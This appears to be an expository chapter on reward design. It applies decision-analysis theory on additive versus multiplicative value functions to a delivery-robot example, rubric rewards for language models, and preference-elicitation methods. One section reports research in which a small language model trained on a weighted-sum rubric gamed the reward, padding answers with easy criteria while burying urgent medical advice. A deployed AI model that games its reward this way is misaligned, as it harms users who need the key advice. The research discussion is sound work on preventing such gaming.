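A correction based on correlation can remove such distinctions, because correlation describes the answers in the training data and is a poor guide to what the criteria mean. If the five consulting criteria separate the responses equally well, the formula from *MatrixReward* gives execution precision the lowest weight, 0.18, and format the highest, 0.22. Format gains weight because it has less in common with the other criteria, though few clients would agree that a report's layout should count for more than its calculations.

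The change from equal weights of 0.20 is small but in the wrong direction, and merging correlated criteria would shift the weights further that way. Data integrity and execution precision had the highest correlation of any pair, yet Asthana and colleagues found that each was sometimes the only criterion keeping a response below their standard for acceptance. A report's calculations can be correct even when they use an invented figure. If the two criteria were merged, a model could learn to write such reports without losing as much reward as it should, and the problem would be worse wherever invented figures are more common than in the training data.

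Grouping criteria by their wording is safer in this respect, since the wording doesn't change with the answers, but it can still group two criteria that differ by one important word. A more reliable test is to describe two outcomes that differ on only one of the criteria and ask an expert whether the difference matters. Suppose the robot comes within a metre of two people and only one of them steps aside. An operator who thinks the two encounters are equally bad can delete the second feature. An operator who thinks one is worse should keep both features and then say how many minutes the whole encounter is worth, so that the two weights together don't exceed that number.

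## Testing whether a weighted sum is the right form

The delivery robot's operator has said that avoiding a close pass is worth 10 minutes. Suppose the designer asks what robot speed the operator had in mind. The operator says about 5 km/h, a walking pace, and adds that at 15 km/h avoiding a close pass would be worth 30 minutes. Both answers are reasonable, but no single weight on close passes fits both. Better weighting questions will not help, because the formula gives a close pass the same weight at every speed.

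Both answers fit a harm, measured in minutes, of

harm = 2 × passes × speed in km/h

Even if the designer added speed to the reward as a feature with its own weight, a close pass would still count for the same number of minutes at every speed, because in a weighted sum an improvement in one feature is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Decision analysts know exactly which preferences a sum can represent, and they have questions to test whether a person has them.

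### Independence conditions

A pair of features is preferentially independent of the rest if the rate at which a person would trade one for the other does not depend on the levels of the rest. Minutes and cents probably meet this condition, since an operator who would pay 4 cents to save a minute on a trip with no close passes would presumably pay the same on a trip with four. Minutes and close passes do not, because the rate at which a person would trade one for the other depends on speed.

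Features are mutually preferentially independent if every group of them is independent of the remaining features in this way. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, if at least three features matter and preferences have no sudden jumps, an additive value function exists if and only if this condition holds. Such a function assigns scores whose sum ranks every outcome correctly. Lecture slides by Bouyssou trace this theory, called conjoint measurement, to Debreu in economics and to Luce and Tukey in psychology.

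The analyst doesn't have to test every group. It is enough to choose one feature, such as time, and test each pair that includes it. For close passes, the question could be:

*The robot passes people at 5 km/h. How many extra minutes would you accept to avoid one close pass? Now suppose it passes them at 15 km/h. Does your answer change?*

Debreu's theorem is about outcomes that are certain. An agent usually learns to maximize its average reward over uncertain outcomes, and this requires a stronger condition. Peter Fishburn showed in 1965 that a sum represents preferences between gambles only under additive independence, which means that the person cares about the odds for each feature separately and not about which levels occur together. The test is a choice between two gambles:

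*Gamble A is an equal chance of 4 close passes at 15 km/h or none at 5 km/h. Gamble B is an equal chance of 4 close passes at 5 km/h or none at 15 km/h. Do you prefer one of them?*

Both gambles offer an even chance of 0 or 4 passes and an even chance of 5 or 15 km/h, so every weighted sum has the same expected value for both. The operator should prefer B, because the average harm is 60 in A and 20 in B.

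An operator can pass Debreu's test and still fail Fishburn's. Suppose an operator always trades minutes for close passes at the same rate, but considers one disastrous trip worse than two mediocre ones with the same total of minutes and passes. A weighted sum would rank single trips correctly for this operator, but a robot that maximized the average of that sum would take gambles the operator would refuse.

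Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book relies on a weaker condition for gambles, called utility independence. A person's preferences between gambles on some features must not depend on the levels at which the other features are fixed. For example, the analyst asks how many close passes, if certain, would be as bad as an equal chance of 0 or 4, once with the speed fixed at 5 km/h and once at 15 km/h. With the harm formula above, the answer is 2 at both speeds, although the harm is three times as large at 15 km/h. If every group of features meets the condition, the right formula is either a sum or the multiplicative form described below.

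### Curved value functions and interactions

The value of a feature can also vary with its own level. For example, going from 4 close passes to 2 may be a bigger relief than going from 2 to 0. The designer can build this kind of curve into the feature, as with the usefulness of floor space. But no change to a single feature can capture an interaction, in which the value of one feature depends on the level of another. To tell them apart, the analyst first varies the number of passes at a fixed speed, which reveals any curve, and then repeats the questions at another speed, which reveals any interaction.

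Value functions are often curved. Langhans and Lienert (2016), in *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, interviewed five river ecologists and a hydraulic engineer about restoring a Swiss river. The experts drew value functions by bisection, which means finding the level that achieves half of the total improvement. Of 74 continuous functions, 81 percent were not straight lines.

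Some of them both rose and fell. The best share of leaf-shredding animals among the river's invertebrates was 20 percent, and the value fell to zero at 0 and at 40 percent. A linear reward with a positive weight on this share would keep increasing above 20 percent, even though more shredders were then a sign of trouble. Edwards's defence of straight lines does not apply here, because it covers only features where more is always better or always worse. But a designer can still use a weighted sum by replacing the share with its distance from 20 percent.

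Sometimes a curve can even remove an apparent interaction. If the operator cared only about passes and speed, and both were above zero, the designer could use their logarithms, because

log(passes × speed) = log(passes) + log(speed)

The sum on the right ranks all combinations correctly. But the trick fails once minutes enter the comparison, because the robot's choice then depends on how many minutes of harm a trip causes, not just which of two trips causes more.

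### A sum that fits only a narrow range

Suppose the designer doesn't know about the product and fits a weighted sum to trips in the first district, where the robot typically makes 2 close passes at 5 km/h. The harm of such a trip is 20. One more pass adds 10 and one more km/h adds 4, so the sum is

harm ≈ 20 + 10 × (passes − 2) + 4 × (speed − 5)

| Close passes | Speed, km/h | True harm | Harm according to the sum |
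|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 6 | 48 | 44 |
| 40 | 5 | 400 | 400 |
| 40 | 15 | 1,200 | 440 |

The true harm minus the sum is always 2 × (passes − 2) × (speed − 5). If trips in the first district have 0 to 4 close passes at 4 to 6 km/h, the error is at most 4 minutes. A designer who checked the sum against the operator's judgements there would find it almost perfect, and might blame the remaining differences on careless answers. The sum even gives the right harm for 40 passes in the crowded district if the robot keeps to 5 km/h. It fails when passes and speed both differ from their usual levels.

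This failure changes the robot's choices. Suppose it can cover 2.5 km by either of two routes. The fast route takes 10 minutes at 15 km/h with 10 close passes, and the slow route takes 30 minutes at 5 km/h with 16 close passes. Counting minutes and harm, the true penalty is 310 for the fast route and 190 for the slow one. The weighted sum gives 150 for the fast route and 190 for the slow one, so the robot takes the fast route.

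On an empty street, the sum makes the opposite error. Speed harms nobody there, so the robot should take 10 minutes instead of 30. But the sum penalizes the extra speed by 40, which is more than the 20 minutes saved, so the robot takes 30 minutes.

Changing the weights cannot correct both choices. The robot must treat the extra 10 km/h as less bad than 20 extra minutes to choose correctly on the empty street, but as worse than 20 extra minutes to choose the slow route in the crowd, since that route takes 20 minutes longer and has more close passes. Curved value functions for passes and speed would not help either, because the same change in speed would still change the total by the same amount in both cases.

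### The multiplicative form

Keeney and Raiffa's alternative to the sum is

1 + K v = (1 + K k₁v₁) × (1 + K k₂v₂) × … × (1 + K kₙvₙ)

As before, each vᵢ runs from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. Each kᵢ is now the value of one feature's swing when every other feature stays at its worst level, as a share of the whole improvement from the worst outcome to the best. These shares need not sum to one. The interaction constant K makes up the difference. With two features, multiplying out gives

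v = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + K k₁k₂v₁v₂

The first two terms are the familiar sum, and the last is the interaction. When both features are at their best, v₁, v₂ and v must all equal 1, so

K = (1 − k₁ − k₂) / (k₁k₂)

For the robot, let passes run from 40 to 0 and speed from 15 to 5 km/h. The worst outcome has a harm of 1,200. Removing all the passes brings the harm to zero, so this swing alone achieves the whole improvement, and k₁ is 1. Slowing to 5 km/h brings the harm down to 400, so k₂ is two thirds. K is then −1, and the formula becomes

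v = v₁ + ⅔v₂ − ⅔v₁v₂

This reproduces the true harm exactly. For instance, with 10 passes at 15 km/h, v₁ is 0.75 and v₂ is 0, so v is 0.75, which corresponds to a harm of 300. The designer can convert v back into minutes of harm and add the trip's duration, so only the part of the reward about passes and speed has to be multiplicative.

With more than two features, a computer solves for K using the same requirement, that v is 1 when every vᵢ is 1. If the separate swings sum to more than 1, K is negative and the features are substitutes, because improving one leaves less to gain from improving another. If they sum to less than 1, K is positive and the features are complements, which are worth more when they improve together. If they sum to exactly 1, K is 0 and the formula reduces to a weighted sum.

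Ordinary swing weighting does not reveal this information. The operator would give 100 points to removing the passes and 67 to slowing down, and the analyst would divide each by the total to get weights of 0.6 and 0.4. This division makes the weights sum to one whether or not a weighted sum is appropriate. To test the formula, the analyst must also ask how each swing alone compares with improving everything at once.

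Langhans and Lienert used a diagram to ask their river experts this question. One line showed the value of improving four objectives together, and another the total from improving them one at a time. The experts could choose a "synergy factor" of 1, meaning a plain sum, or 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 for increasingly strong synergy. The factor appears to be the sum of the separate swings.

On that reading, four equally weighted objectives with a factor of 0.5 have swings of 0.125 each, and K is about 3.9. A river with two objectives at their best level and two at their worst scores 0.31, while one with all four halfway scores 0.36. A weighted sum would give both rivers 0.5. The multiplicative form scores the balanced river higher, but by a smaller margin than taking the minimum, which would give the first river 0 and the second 0.5.

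### How often people reject the sum

Langhans and Lienert explained three formulas to the experts (the weighted sum, the minimum and the multiplicative form) and let them choose one for each branch of the value tree. The experts chose the multiplicative form in 37 of 49 cases, the sum in 12 and the minimum in none. For the biological branches, they rejected the sum in 25 of 26 cases. They did not want thriving insects to make up fully for a lack of fish.

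However, the 49 choices came from only six people, so they are not independent evidence. The hydraulic engineer chose the sum everywhere, and the four experts who had to combine the physical, chemical and biological state of the river split evenly. The experts also chose from a short list after discussing what each formula implied. Someone who has just heard that a sum lets a healthy insect population compensate for dead fish may reject it more readily than their actual trade-offs justify.

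Other studies inferred the formula from people's judgements. Reichert, Niederberger and colleagues (2019), in *The need for unconventional value aggregation techniques*, worked with officials and consultants to value the physical condition of Swiss lake shores. The value functions that best fitted the participants' stated preferences were strongly non-additive. Reichert and colleagues conclude that analysts should test the formula during the interviews, which can also increase confidence in a weighted sum where it fits.

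*Identifying non-additive multi-attribute value functions based on uncertain indifference statements* (2019) describes a more systematic test. The method asks several trade-off questions for each pair of features, at different levels, instead of just one. For example, the robot's operator might be asked how many minutes a close pass is equivalent to at 5 km/h and again at 15 km/h. A statistical model is then used to estimate how uncertain the answers are and to compare several candidate formulas. Allowing for uncertainty is essential, because an operator who says 10 minutes at one speed and 12 at another may just be imprecise, while answers of 10 and 30 are hard to explain that way. The method was workable with four experts on Swiss rivers, and non-additive formulas were relevant for them too.

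*Incorporating MCDA into HTA* reports that the weighted sum is by far the most common formula in health technology assessment, which evaluates drugs and other treatments, and that many of its uses there violate preferential independence. In *Evaluating childbirth options for women with obesity* (Wyss, Lienert and Aubry, 2026), a midwife, an obstetrician and a woman with obesity all rejected the idea that a good result on one goal could fully make up for a bad result on another. So did three experts who helped combine different maternal complications into one score.

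These studies don't establish how often people in general reject weighted sums. All the detailed interviews were Swiss, Judit Lienert took part in two of the studies, and most were about ecosystems, whose parts depend on one another. But the studies show that a designer should not assume additivity just because an operator has answered every weighting question.

### The case for keeping the sum

A formula can misdescribe someone's preferences and still choose the right option. Wyss and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a power mean,

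v = (Σ kᵢvᵢ^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ = 1 gives the weighted sum and lower values allow less compensation. They set γ to 0.2, which is a severe penalty for imbalance. An option with perfect scores on half the weight and zeros on the other half gets 0.03, whereas an option that scores 0.5 throughout still gets 0.5. Yet when they went back to a sum, the ranking of the five childbirth options was stable.

This was a fairly easy test, because almost any formula in which better scores raise the total would have ranked vaginal birth first. Vaginal birth did clearly better than caesarean birth on natural processes and on cost, and about as well on most other goals.

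*Comparing multi-criteria decision analysis and integrated assessment* reports a similar result for long-term water supply planning. Five models, ranging from an equal-weight average to more complex ones using stakeholders' preferences, identified the same best alternatives, although their full rankings differed. By contrast, Martin and Mazzotta reanalysed published data and found that assumptions about compensation could change the ranking.

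In 1996, Theodor Stewart made a more general case for the sum by simulating decision makers whose true preferences were known. Additive models still performed fairly well when preferential independence was violated. Replacing curved value functions with straight lines did more harm, so an analyst with limited time may do better to ask about the shape of the value functions first.

Keeney defends the weighted sum by arguing that a failed independence test usually means the list of features needs work. In the robot example, passes and speed matter only because fast, close passes frighten or injure people. The designer can replace them with a single feature, the total of the robot's speeds at all its close passes, and give it a weight of 2. Ten close passes at 15 km/h then give a feature value of 150 and a harm of 300. The reward is again a weighted sum, and it is correct for both the crowd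 and the empty street.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu took a related approach to robot rewards in 2025. In their example, a robot's distance from a stove matters more when the stove is hot, although the person's preference for safety over efficiency has not changed. They therefore let the context adjust the feature and keep the underlying preference fixed, so the robot does not need a new reward for every context.

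This repair works best when the interacting features are means to something else that the designer can measure. It is less promising for the river, where the ecologists may value both fish and insects and also want neither to fail. In that case, the designer could keep the sum and add interaction terms. *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (2019) does this with a bonus or a penalty for each interacting pair. But ten features have 45 pairs, so someone still has to work out which ones matter.

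The evidence for the sum is also strongest for decisions among options that the analyst already has, because the analyst can rank them under several formulas and see whether the choice changes. A robot, however, will meet options that nobody has listed. In the first district, any such check would support the sum for passes and speed, yet the sum fails at 40 passes and 15 km/h. The analyst can find the problem before the robot encounters those levels by asking an independence question, but only if the question covers levels well outside the usual range.

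### Rubrics in which easy criteria pay for essential ones

In a rubric reward, a language model can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the damage this can do by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions with a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. Coverage, the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness, the score on criteria that physicians had written about the main decision in each case, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

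The trained model wrote answers four times as long as before. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that advice to see a doctor should not be buried in text.

The researchers could see this incentive in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the reward by about one point.

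Their remedy is to group the criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose a model recommends urgent care correctly 20 percent of the time and meets each of two easy criteria 90 percent of the time. With a sum and weights of 1, raising any of these rates by ten percentage points adds 0.1 to the average reward. If the three criteria form a group worth 3, and the model meets them independently, the average reward is

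3 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486

Raising the rate for urgent care by ten points now adds 0.243, while the same increase for an easy criterion adds 0.054. The model therefore gains most by improving the advice it usually gets wrong. In terms of the multiplicative form, this is an extreme case of complements, because each criterion alone is worth nothing.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
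|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

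A failure clause names something, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels a group's credit. Changing the weights did not help, although the researchers tried only one alternative set. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that the sum itself caused part of the loss.

It is weaker evidence that "all or nothing" is the right replacement. Partial credit within groups did about as well, and so did asking the judge for one overall score. What these rewards have in common is that the judge considers related criteria together. All of them also left the model well below its untrained level of appropriateness. The rewards for separate groups still add up, so a long answer can go on collecting credit from one group after failing another. (The untrained model's high appropriateness came partly from cautious answers that left out much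 of what the detailed rubrics asked for.)

The benefit also depended on the subject. In science, where a criterion might require deriving a particular result, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups.

### Gates and graphs

A simpler way to limit compensation is to give no reward unless certain criteria are met. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about images and label each criterion as essential or additional. The reward is zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise it is the usual weighted sum.

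Yu and colleagues' full method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data, compared with training only on checks of the final answer. But the method also changed how the judge checked criteria and rescaled the scores, and they do not report how much of the gain came from the gate.

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, use a more limited gate for AI agents that operate software tools. An agent that breaks a non-negotiable rule gets a penalty score on one dimension, such as the safe use of tools, and the reward is a weighted average of up to four dimensions. Their method reduced one model's average risk score from 52.7 to 15.9 percent, again without a separate test of the gate. Helpfulness is another dimension, so a very helpful agent can still offset part of the penalty, and the weights need as much care as in any other weighted sum.

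Strict gates give the model less to learn from in training. GRPO, the algorithm all these researchers used, learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all the criteria into a single group, about two thirds of the sets of answers received identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them.

Gates also magnify the judge's mistakes. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, compared a weighted sum with hard gates and with a softer method. They first had a language model draw a graph of which criteria depend on which others. For example, an answer should get credit for using evidence only if its facts are right. If the judge gives a criterion a probability pᵢ of being met, and it depends on one other criterion with an adjusted probability qⱼ, the method reduces it to

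qᵢ = pᵢ × (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ)

Here λ is the share of credit that remains when the prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion applies only if the prerequisite holds. Suppose the judge is 90 percent sure that an answer uses evidence but only 10 percent sure that its facts are right. A sum would count the use of evidence at 0.9. With a strong prerequisite, the graph reduces this to 0.25, and a hard gate would remove it.

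Averaged over medical, writing and legal benchmarks, one model scored 66.4 when trained with the sum, 64.0 with hard gates and 72.6 with the graph. A second model scored 66.6, 64.1 and 73.9. Hard gates therefore did worse than the sum, which ignores the dependencies. In human-labelled cases where the prerequisites really were met, the gates kept only 23 percent of the credit the answer deserved, while the graph kept 65 percent.

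This seems to conflict with *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where groups of criteria that must all hold were successful. One possible explanation is that the judge in that paper gave one verdict on each whole group, whereas the hard gates combined separate verdicts, so one mistaken failure could remove the credit for several other criteria.

Lv and colleagues also tested something close to Keeney's remedy. They kept the sum but rewrote each criterion to include its prerequisite, such as "uses evidence, and the facts are right". This raised the average over both models from 66.5 to 70.2, about half of the gain from using the graph, which scored 73.3.

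The graph helps only if its links describe real dependencies. On the medical benchmark, the real graph scored 62.9, the plain sum 56.7, and a graph with randomly rearranged links 55.8. The graph also covers only cases where failing one criterion reduces the credit for another, so it would miss cases where two criteria are alternatives to each other.

A rubric's writer can check for either kind of interaction by asking the same question the robot's designer should have asked. For example, an expert could judge how much a reminder to stay hydrated improves each of two answers about a patient with chest pain, one that recommends urgent care and one that does not. If the expert thinks the reminder improves the first answer slightly and does nothing for the second, the two criteria interact, and no single weight on hydration will be right for both answers.

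## Inferring weights from comparisons of outcomes

Most of the procedures so far ask a person to state a weight, a price or a point of indifference. Reward designers more often show a person two outcomes, ask which is better, and infer the weights from the answers. For example, the delivery robot's operator might compare the quick trip (12 minutes, 30 cents, 3 close passes) with the careful one (25 minutes, 40 cents, 1 close pass) and choose the careful one.

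### Fitting weights to choices

The operator's choice implies that avoiding two close passes is worth more than 13 minutes and 10 cents. If w is the vector of weights and Φ lists a trip's total for each feature, then

w·(Φ(careful) − Φ(quick)) > 0

This inequality rules out half of all possible weight vectors, those on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The remaining vectors form a half-space. Each further answer can rule out more, and the vectors that remain are consistent with all the operator's answers.

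People contradict themselves, so after enough questions there may be nothing left. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by treating every answer as partly random:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B))))

With the robot's true penalties, the careful trip's reward is 4.5 higher, so the operator has a 98.9 percent chance of choosing it. If all the weights were a tenth as large, the careful trip would still rank first, but the chance would be only 61 percent. The designer chooses the weights that make the operator's actual answers most probable. The ratios between those weights describe the operator's trade-offs, and their overall size describes how consistently the operator answers. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses Bradley-Terry for simulated human answers and half-spaces for answers assumed to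 contain no noise, such as a language model's.

Decision analysts have long done something similar with ratings. In Baron's description, a person rates many whole options, and the analyst fits a simple model to find how much of one feature makes up for a change in another. Psychologists call this functional measurement, and market researchers call a version of it conjoint analysis. If an extra minute lowered the operator's rating of a trip by 0.05 points and an extra close pass lowered it by 0.5 points, a close pass would matter as much as 10 extra minutes.

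Fitted weights should avoid the insensitivity to range that distorts stated ones. The two trips differ by two close passes and 13 minutes, and those amounts go straight into the formula, so the operator never has to say how important close passes are over some unspecified range. Baron adds that utility is the extent to which an outcome achieves someone's goals. That depends on what happens, not on the other options available, so a minute should be worth the same in any list of options.

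He allows two exceptions. A prize of $80 may be more disappointing if the first prize was $160, and some numbers, such as a raw exam score or the "total harmonic distortion" of an audio system, mean little without a range. Minutes and counts of close passes can be understood without one.

However, people may not use the exact amounts they are shown. In a 1995 study that Baron cites, Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips asked people what they would pay for car safety devices. On average, they offered only 20 percent more for a device that prevented 12 injuries per 100,000 than for one that prevented 4.

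### Range effects in judgements of whole options

Early results were encouraging. In 1991 Beattie and Baron varied the ranges of features in rating tasks and found no effect on the trade-offs for several pairs of features. They found effects for other pairs, mainly when a feature's numbers, such as exam grades, had no clear connection to anything people care about. Lynch and colleagues mostly found no range effects in ratings of hypothetical cars, except in one study with novice buyers. But in 1994 Mellers and Cooke found range effects even for features with an obvious meaning, such as an apartment's distance from campus.

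The regression procedure that von Nitzsch and Weber tested also reduced the problem without removing it. Economists have since found range effects in purchases. *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (2022) describes a laboratory experiment that varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products. Price increases that widened the range led people to buy more, and the average participant's willingness to pay rose by about 17 percent. Stated weights err in the same direction, making a dollar count for too little when prices range more widely.

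A designer can't simply correct for this, because the effect sometimes goes the other way. *Range Effects in Economic Choice* (Bondi, Csaba and colleagues, 2025) reports strong evidence both for models in which a fixed difference looks smaller against a wider range and for models in which a wide range attracts attention and gets too much weight. The two kinds of evidence come from different contexts and experimental designs.

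### Effects of magnitude

Baron noticed that Beattie and Baron, like Mellers and Cooke, had raised the largest amounts whenever they widened a range, so people might have been responding to the size of the numbers. A well-known problem by Tversky and Kahneman shows how that could happen. Most people say they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but very few would do it to save $5 on a $125 jacket. They seem to judge the saving as a proportion of the price.

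Baron also asked the 53 people in his CD player experiment about a television at three times the price, to look at range and magnitude separately. In one task, they rated lists of offers that differed in price, travel time and warranty. Some lists had prices from $80 to $120 and travel times from 30 to 90 minutes. Others had prices from $90 to $110 and travel times from zero to two hours. Changing the ranges had almost no effect. The ratings implied that an hour was worth $46.13 with the wide price range and $43.60 with the narrow one.

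Tripling the prices had a large effect: the ratings implied about $20 an hour at one price level and $89 at the other. (Baron's text gives the higher figure for the cheaper goods, but this contradicts his introduction and his other measures, so he probably swapped the labels.) Tripling the prices also tripled their range, but changing the range alone had made no difference, so their magnitude is the more likely cause.

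The same people said they would pay $16 to save an hour when buying the CD player and about $29 when buying the television. Baron asked four versions of this question, and in each one the value of an hour rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.0 when the price tripled.

In a third task, they compared intervals directly, such as the difference between $90 and $100 and the difference between 30 and 90 minutes. Baron then doubled the price interval and halved the time interval. Someone who ignored the amounts completely would have implied that an hour was worth four times as much as before. The implied value of an hour rose by a factor of about 1.5 for the CD player and 2.2 for the television, so people adjusted for the amounts, but not enough.

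A second experiment, with 80 people, is closer to what reward designers do. Each screen showed purchases described by price and travel time. The first two purchases set a range, which was wide for time and narrow for price or the reverse, and the next two tested its effect. People rated each purchase separately on half of the screens and compared the purchases two at a time on the other half.

The price range affected the separate ratings but had no significant effect on the comparisons. In the separate ratings, people favoured the cheaper test purchase by 0.30 points on a nine-point scale when the range was narrow, and the quicker one by 0.34 when it was wide. Baron's explanation is that someone who has just given a very cheap item a high rating feels obliged to rate the next item lower, whereas someone comparing two items can ignore the rest of the screen. Adding $100 to every price had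 no significant effect in either format.

This result is encouraging for designers who use pairwise comparisons, but it has limits. Everyone saw wide and narrow ranges in random order, so people may have formed a stable idea of the overall range during the session. An operator who only compares trips from one district can't do that. The jacket problem also asks for a choice between two concrete outcomes, yet it produces a large magnitude effect.

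Suppose that trip length affects the robot's operator as price affected Baron's subjects, so that the number of minutes worth spending to avoid a close pass doubles when trips are three times as long. If weights fitted to trips of about 20 minutes make avoiding a close pass worth 10 minutes, weights fitted to trips of about an hour would make it worth 20. The answers within each set could be consistent, so neither fit would reveal a problem. A designer who pooled the two sets would get a figure that depended on how many long trips were included. A robot using the first set of weights would not take a 15-minute detour to avoid a close pass on an hour-long trip, although the operator would.

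The designer can check for this by adding 40 minutes to both the quick trip and the careful trip and asking again. Under a linear reward the choice must stay the same, because the difference between the trips has not changed. If the operator's choice does change, the designer can ask why. An answer like "Thirteen minutes is nothing on a trip that long" suggests proportional thinking, while "The food will be cold by then anyway" is a good reason to use a curved value function for time.

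### Choosing features by their causes

Shi and Knox begin with the operator's objectives, as Keeney advised, and list measurable variables for each. The list is usually too long, and some variables are effects of others. They then choose the least demanding set of variables that still accounts for everything the designer cares about.

The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect and gives each variable a cost of measurement. A variable is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. For the robot, hard braking and close passes both make pedestrians feel unsafe, and close passes also make them step aside. Suppose logging braking or close passes costs 1 each, counting the people who step aside costs 2, and surveying pedestrians costs 10. The lowest-cost selection that covers all four variables is braking and close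 passes, for a total of 2.

For larger graphs, Shi and Knox show that the problem is equivalent to finding the minimum-cost set of variables that blocks every causal path from the root causes to the variables of interest. Standard network-flow algorithms solve this quickly. If two variables influence each other, as trip time and collisions may, the designer must first remove one of the arrows between them.

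The rule leaves out "people who step aside" once close passes are included, which avoids penalizing one event twice. It also rules out gentle braking as a substitute for feeling safe, because close passes also make people feel unsafe. This works only if the designer has thought of every important cause.

A weighted sum can also be wrong even when its features cover an effect's causes. The number of close passes and the robot's speed cover the harm from the passes, but no weighted sum of the two led to the right choice both in the crowd and on the empty street. The designer would still need to ask an independence question and then use the product of the two as a feature.

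### Cutting the space of weights

Shi and Knox find the weights by repeatedly cutting the set of possible weight vectors. Their algorithm calculates a centre of the remaining set and invents two trips whose comparison makes a cut there, so either answer removes a large part of the set. The number of questions grows in proportion to

n log κ, where κ = nR/ε

Here n is the number of features, R is the size of the initial set, and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. Because of the logarithm, each halving of the tolerated error adds only a fixed number of questions for a given number of features.

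With two features, the method is bisection. Suppose the designer knows that avoiding a close pass is worth between 0 and 30 minutes to the operator, whose true figure is 10. The operator answers the algorithm's questions about whether they would spend 15 minutes to avoid a pass (no), then 7.5 (yes), 11.25 (no), 9.4 (yes) and 10.3 (no). These five answers narrow the range to between 9.4 and 10.3 minutes.

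Now suppose the operator misreads the second question and answers no. The range becomes 0 to 7.5. The next questions are about 3.75, 5.6 and 6.6 minutes, and the operator truthfully answers yes each time. The procedure ends with a narrow range, 6.6 to 7.5 minutes, and no contradictions. But every value in that range is below 7.75, so the robot will take the quick trip instead of the careful one.

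Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that their method never asks the same question twice and that its constraints never conflict. Decision analysts ask redundant questions because conflicting answers expose a mistake. In the example, the only sign of a mistake is that the last three answers all pushed towards the upper end of the range, which would also happen if the true value were just under 7.5. Shi and Knox report no experiment or human study, so nobody knows how often a person's mistakes would lead the procedure to the wrong weights.

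The designer could check for consistency with only a few more questions. The position of a cut depends only on the ratios of the differences between two trips, so exchanging 10 minutes for one close pass gives the same cut as exchanging 40 minutes for four. The algorithm does not fix the overall size of the differences, and Shi and Knox suggest choosing one that the person finds meaningful. If the designer asks some questions at two sizes, the answers should match if the reward is linear. A different answer could mean a slip, a magnitude effect or a curved value function, and the designer can then ask the operator which it was.

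### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Designers also need a way to measure how well a finished reward function matches someone's preferences. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC. A trajectory is a full record of what an agent did, such as one of the robot's trips. The coefficient compares how a person and a reward function order the same pairs of trajectories:

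TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The TAC ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If the operator ranks ten pairs of trips without ties, and the reward function orders eight the same way, reverses one and ties the other, the TAC is 7/√(10 × 9), or about 0.74.

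Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + TAC)/2. A TAC of 0.74 then means that 87 percent of pairs are in the right order, and a TAC of 0.2 means that only 60 percent are, compared with an average of 50 percent from guessing. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the TAC.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people who work with reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. Participants had to choose good reward functions for a small test problem. Seeing the coefficient raised their success rate by 41 percent, and 82 percent preferred having it.

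The coefficient counts a mistake in comparing two nearly equal trips the same as a mistake in comparing a safe trip with a disastrous one. It also takes the operator's answers as correct, so if those answers contain a magnitude effect, a reward function that reproduces the effect will score higher than one that does not.

### EARS

Experience-free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, is for tasks where trying out behaviour is slow or dangerous. Two language models first hold a scripted conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They agree on a few measurable features and write a short program for each. For a policy on pandemic lockdowns, the features might include the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the rules. The models also guess each feature's lowest and highest total over an episode.

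EARS then generates outcomes by drawing values at random within those ranges. From many candidate pairs, it selects the one whose ranking varies most across the weights that are still plausible. The two outcomes differ in at most two features, so each comparison is a yes-or-no version of the trade-off question.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect such pairs to be easier to judge, but their program sets every other feature to zero, which is a problem if the features interact. If the robot's features were minutes, close passes and speed, the operator would compare minutes with close passes at a speed of zero, where a close pass harms nobody.

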